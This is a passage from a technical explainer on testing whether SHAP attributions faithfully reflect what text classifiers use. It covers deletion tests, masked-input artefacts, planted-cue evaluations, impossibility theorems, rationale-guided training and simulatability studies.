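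| Explanation for the mismatch | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a cue people ignore | Add or remove the final full stop in many ordinary reviews | Predictions move in a consistent direction |
| SHAP misreports the model | Make the same edits and compare the result with the SHAP scores | Predictions hardly move, although the full stop scores highly |
| The reader misreads the score | Show the full stop and another word in the same shade | The reader rates the full stop lower |

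For the edits, a developer could copy 200 reviews, add or remove only the final full stop in each copy, and run the classifier on both versions. If the average probability of "positive" is 12 percentage points higher with the full stop, the classifier uses the full stop. Reviews with probabilities near 0.5 are the most useful, because a probability of 0.99 can barely rise. Adding a comma instead of a full stop would test whether the classifier reacts to any extra punctuation mark.

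The reader can be tested without the classifier. If she rates the full stop below a word of the same shade, she has misread the display, as some participants did in the studies by Schuff and colleagues. Printing the scores as numbers would help to show why. If her rating of the full stop then rises to match the other word's, the colours were probably the problem. If it stays low, she is probably rating what she thinks should matter. Misreading can't explain a mismatch with human rationales, because those annotators marked words before seeing any scores.

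### Deletion tests

For the usual test of faithfulness, which is to delete the tokens with the highest scores, DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

Here $x$ is the whole text, $R$ is the set of top-ranked tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the label it predicted for the whole text. High comprehensiveness means that removing $R$ lowers $p$ substantially, while low sufficiency means that $R$ alone gives nearly the same $p$ as the whole text.

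The classifier gives the hotel review a 0.92 probability of being positive. Suppose the probability falls to 0.55 without SHAP's top two tokens, "Lovely" and the full stop, and is 0.90 with only those two. Their comprehensiveness is then 0.37 and their sufficiency is 0.02. If deleting the annotator's choice, "Lovely staff", lowers the probability only to 0.61, its comprehensiveness is 0.31. People would find "Lovely staff" more convincing, but SHAP's top two tokens are closer to what this classifier uses.

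If deleting a token doesn't change the prediction, the result is harder to interpret, because a remaining token may have the same effect, as with "superb" and "brilliant". A developer who deletes one of the three full stops in a review could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores full stops.

### How masked text can mislead the model

SHAP and deletion tests both run the model on texts with missing tokens, which may be unlike any text the model has seen before. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of visible tokens, so when it scores a token, half of the other tokens are hidden on average. BERT's original training hid no more than about 15% of the tokens in a text, and training it as a classifier usually involves no mask tokens.

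This can produce a high score for a token that makes no difference in real reviews. Take the one-word review "Lovely." and these invented outputs:

| Visible tokens | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Full stop | 0.7 |
| "Lovely" | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The full stop raises the model's output by 0.2 if it is added first and doesn't change it if it is added second, so its SHAP value is +0.1. That value comes entirely from a text made up of a mask token and a full stop, which no guest would write.

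The 0.7 may arise because the classifier treats full stops as a sign of satisfaction, though "Lovely" may already make "positive" so likely that adding one has no visible effect. Or the classifier may only be reacting oddly to a lone full stop among mask tokens. Adding a full stop to a neutral review, such as "The room was on the third floor", can separate these explanations. If "positive" becomes more likely, the classifier does use full stops as a cue. Otherwise, the score probably describes the model's reaction to masked text. SHAP's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the second a reader who applies the score to real reviews will be wrong.

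A deletion test can't reliably catch this error if it uses the same placeholder as SHAP, because the model may react in the same odd way both times. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, object to deletion tests because they create inputs unlike the training data and because there is no known correct explanation to compare the results with.

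### Planting a cue

One solution is to train a model on a cue that the researchers have planted. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* for two film-review datasets and one of toxic comments. They wanted a known answer because attribution methods can disagree. For one BERT classifier and one film review, the token "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth.

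Their procedure has four main steps:

1. Take some of the texts, insert made-up tokens, and set each label according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive". In a harder version, the order of two tokens decides the label.
2. Train one model on the original data plus these altered texts, and a second model on the original data only.
3. Test both on new texts with planted tokens. The first should be almost always right, and the second should do no better than chance.
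4. Check whether the attribution method ranks the planted tokens highest.

The third step shows that the first model uses the planted tokens and that nothing else in those texts predicts the label. The models trained with the cue classified at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly, while those trained without it classified 50% correctly. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the planted cue did not noticeably damage the classifiers.

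The table shows precision for BERT, which is the share of a method's top tokens that were planted. Each range covers nine results, one for each of three kinds of cue in three datasets.

| Method | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, L2 norm | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradients, averaged | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients, best version | 0.47 | 0.99 |
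| LIME, best version | 0.59 | 1.00 |

As with human rationales, the results depended heavily on how the researchers condensed the gradients into one number, but no method was best in every case. On an LSTM, the L2 norm had a precision of only about 0.5 in most tests, while Gradient × Input always found single planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues didn't test SHAP. The closest method they tested was LIME, which also hides random sets of tokens. On BERT, LIME found single planted tokens almost every time, but its precision for two-token cues ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. For one two-token cue, precision was 0.88 when LIME replaced hidden tokens with BERT's unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token. The researchers suggest this is because the classifier's training data for the task includes the unknown-word token but not the mask token. SHAP uses the mask token by default for BERT,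 so it may have the same weakness, but that would need testing.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also altered datasets so they knew which features a model had to use. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales that models select, and recommended testing new methods this way before deploying them.

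Sun and colleagues adapted the idea for models that write answers. They gave a model a false passage, such as one placing the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model would otherwise answer "Newport" but now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight "Ankara". They tested four methods, but not SHAP. All four became less accurate as the passages got longer. With two passages, the method that masks one token at a time tended to favour the later one.

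A developer could check SHAP on the hotel classifier by training a copy on reviews with a planted cue, such as a made-up closing mark that decides the label, and seeing whether SHAP ranks that mark first. If it does, SHAP's score for the full stop in the original classifier is more believable, but it could still be wrong, because the copy is a different model with a much simpler cue. She should also test SHAP on texts with no cue, because SHAP scored some positions higher than others even in the random texts of Kamp and colleagues.

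### What the impossibility theorems prove

SHAP scores are also mathematically limited in what they can reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this limit for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get if its own effect were the whole model.

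The theorem is about how a model responds to small changes in one feature. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly. She can use any rule she likes to decide, as long as it depends only on the attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

In this example, specificity is the rule's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is its chance of being right about a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Flipping a coin without looking at the scores gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on SHAP scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

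The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, whose SHAP value is the output minus the average output. Suppose one model predicts a guest's satisfaction as 0.6 at every room price. A second model also predicts 0.6 at £100, but its prediction rises from 0.5 at £90 to 0.7 at £110 and averages 0.6 over all hotels. At £100, the price has a SHAP value of 0 in both models, although only the second responds to a small change in price. More generally, the researchers show that changing a model's predictions far from a given case can give the feature any SHAP value in that case, without changing how the model behaves nearby.

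The proof requires that the feature can take a range of values around its current one, that the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest, and that the family of possible models includes ones that bend in this way. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition.

The theorem concerns guarantees over all the models in a family, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular classifier. Training might produce only models for which SHAP works well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP was close to guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tables, gradients and LIME could do better. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction for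 between a quarter and a half of the models.

None of these experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because a token can't be increased by 10% as a number can. The researchers expect the same result for features with more than a few distinct values, but a token has only two, visible or hidden. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a developer can use SHAP to predict what happens when she deletes the full stop. Still, a similar problem exists in text, as the SHAP value of 0 for "bad" in "not bad" showed.

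The theorem is also irrelevant to whether SHAP picks the words people would mark. Its practical lesson is to choose a precise question and then run the model many times to answer it, as in the test with 200 pairs of reviews.

### SHAP and language models choose sentences

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested SHAP by deleting sentences from transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had rated the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight smaller language models, such as BERT, to predict these ratings and used SHAP to rank the sentences in each transcript. They also asked nine larger language models to rate the transcripts and pick the ten most influential sentences. They then deleted the ten sentences one at a time and recorded how the predicted rating changed.

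The table gives the average change per deletion for six of the models, in points on the 7-point scale. A positive number means the rating fell.

| Model that gives the rating | Sentences chosen by | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
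| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

All of these effects are small. Even for BERT large, deleting ten sentences lowered the rating by only about a third of a point in total. Qwen3, which SHAP did not explain, has the largest average. Across all the models, the averages are almost the same, at 0.018 for SHAP's choices and 0.017 for the larger models' own choices. The averages are also imperfect measures of influence, because a deletion that raises the rating cancels one that lowers it.

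The better evidence for SHAP comes from a fairer comparison, deleting either SHAP's sentences or the larger models' picks from the input of the same model. For the three smaller models in this comparison, deleting SHAP's sentences changed the ratings much more. But SHAP had an obvious advantage, because its scores came from running the model being tested, which the larger models had no access to. Deleting SHAP's top sentence also often changed the larger models' own ratings, while later deletions made little further difference.

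The smaller models' predictions were off by about one point on average, no better than giving every lesson the same middling rating. DeBERTa's predictions were nearly all close to 4. SHAP may therefore have faithfully explained what little these models learned from the transcripts, but it might do better or worse on a model that had learned more.

The dataset has no human rationales, so the study tests only faithfulness. SHAP and the larger models shared only one or two of their ten sentences on average, and nobody knows which choice an expert observer would find more sensible. Bueno and colleagues suggest asking people to judge some of the sentences.

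### Training classifiers towards human rationales

If the tests show that the classifier really uses full stops, a developer can try to change the classifier. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, tested a way of doing this on hate speech from *HateXplain*, tweets and film reviews. Their training combines two goals:

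$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. For the second, the model receives only fragments of each text. This second penalty is low if the words people marked support the correct label more strongly than random words from the same text do. Increasing $w_2$ gives more weight to the human marks.

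The researchers trained a series of models with different weights and picked one that seemed a good compromise. The table shows how some of these models differed from a model trained only on labels, with SHAP as the explanation method. AUPRC measures agreement with the marked words. The researchers reversed the sign of sufficiency, so a positive number is an improvement in every column.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
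|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HateXplain*, DistilBERT | −0.29 | +0.85 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| *HateXplain*, BERT-Large | −0.73 | +8.79 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| *HateXplain*, word counts | −9.35 | +5.98 | +0.13 | −0.09 |
| Tweets, DistilBERT | +0.09 | +4.79 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | −0.56 | +0.50 | +0.13 | −0.02 |

The match with people improved in every row, usually with little loss of accuracy, though the word-count model lost more than nine points. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the models using the same test data on which they report results. They also trained only the final layer of each language model, which limits how much training could change how the model processes text.

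SHAP was the same before and after the training, so the higher match must come from a change in the models. That doesn't prove the models now rely on the marked words as people do. Sufficiency improved in most rows, but this may be because the training had made the models more used to short fragments, which the sufficiency test also uses. Comprehensiveness hardly changed, so there is little sign that the models came to depend more on their top-ranked words.

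Suppose the same training lowers the full stop's score in the hotel review from +0.14 to +0.02. The developer should then repeat the test with the pairs of reviews. If the full stop no longer changes the predictions, she has fixed the classifier. If it still changes them, the classifier still has the problem, but the SHAP score no longer shows it.

### Plausibility as a goal

Researchers disagree about whether to make explanations more plausible. Resck and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg argued against it in 2021 on ethical grounds, because a method that aims to convince people may give them false reasons for what the model did. For example, if a booking site adjusted its explanations to ignore punctuation, its managers might never find out why the classifier gives lower ratings to guests who write on their phones and leave out the full stop.

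Resck and colleagues reply that they change the model's reasoning and leave the explanation method alone, expecting better explanations to follow. They also cite Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, who argued in 2022 that when two methods are equally correct, the one that agrees better with people may be preferable because it is easier to understand. For example, if two equally correct displays showed that a classifier had relied on "not bad", most people would more quickly understand the one that coloured the whole phrase than the one that coloured only "not".

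Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. The second depends on the methods being equally correct, which is hard to establish because of the problems with deletion tests described above. Resck and colleagues assume that the explanation method is perfectly faithful, though they admit that no such method is known. Retraining the model is therefore easier to defend than adjusting the explanation, but only if someone checks afterwards what the model responds to. Retraining can also remove a useful cue just because people wouldn't think of it, which may partly explain why the word-count model lost so much accuracy.

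### Predicting the model from its explanations

If plausible explanations are supposed to be more usable, one can test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this for attributions turned into sentences, but the predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, rather than a person. They used DeepSeek-R1 as a check.

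Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each answer, the researchers used L-SHAP, an approximation of SHAP, to find the most influential sentence in the passage and the most influential word in that sentence. They put these into fixed phrases such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence...". GPT-5-mini then predicted the same model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without this explanation. The table shows how much the explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

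| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words, which are closest to what a SHAP heat map shows, did not help, which makes sense because they sometimes only repeated part of the answer. For example, when Llama named Arthur Woolf as the holder of a patent, the explanation was that "Arthur" was the most important token.

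Influential sentences look much more useful. For Llama, they also did better than randomly chosen sentences, which added only 4.5 points. But the published instructions to GPT-5-mini don't include the passage, so an explanation that quotes a sentence from it gives the predictor new facts. Those facts may help to answer the second question even if they aren't about how the model works. The benefit also depended heavily on the predictor. With DeepSeek-R1, influential sentences improved predictions about Llama by only 3.9 points.

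Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding. The closest evidence from people is Schuff's experiment, where neither colours nor bars clearly helped participants predict a sentiment classifier's output.
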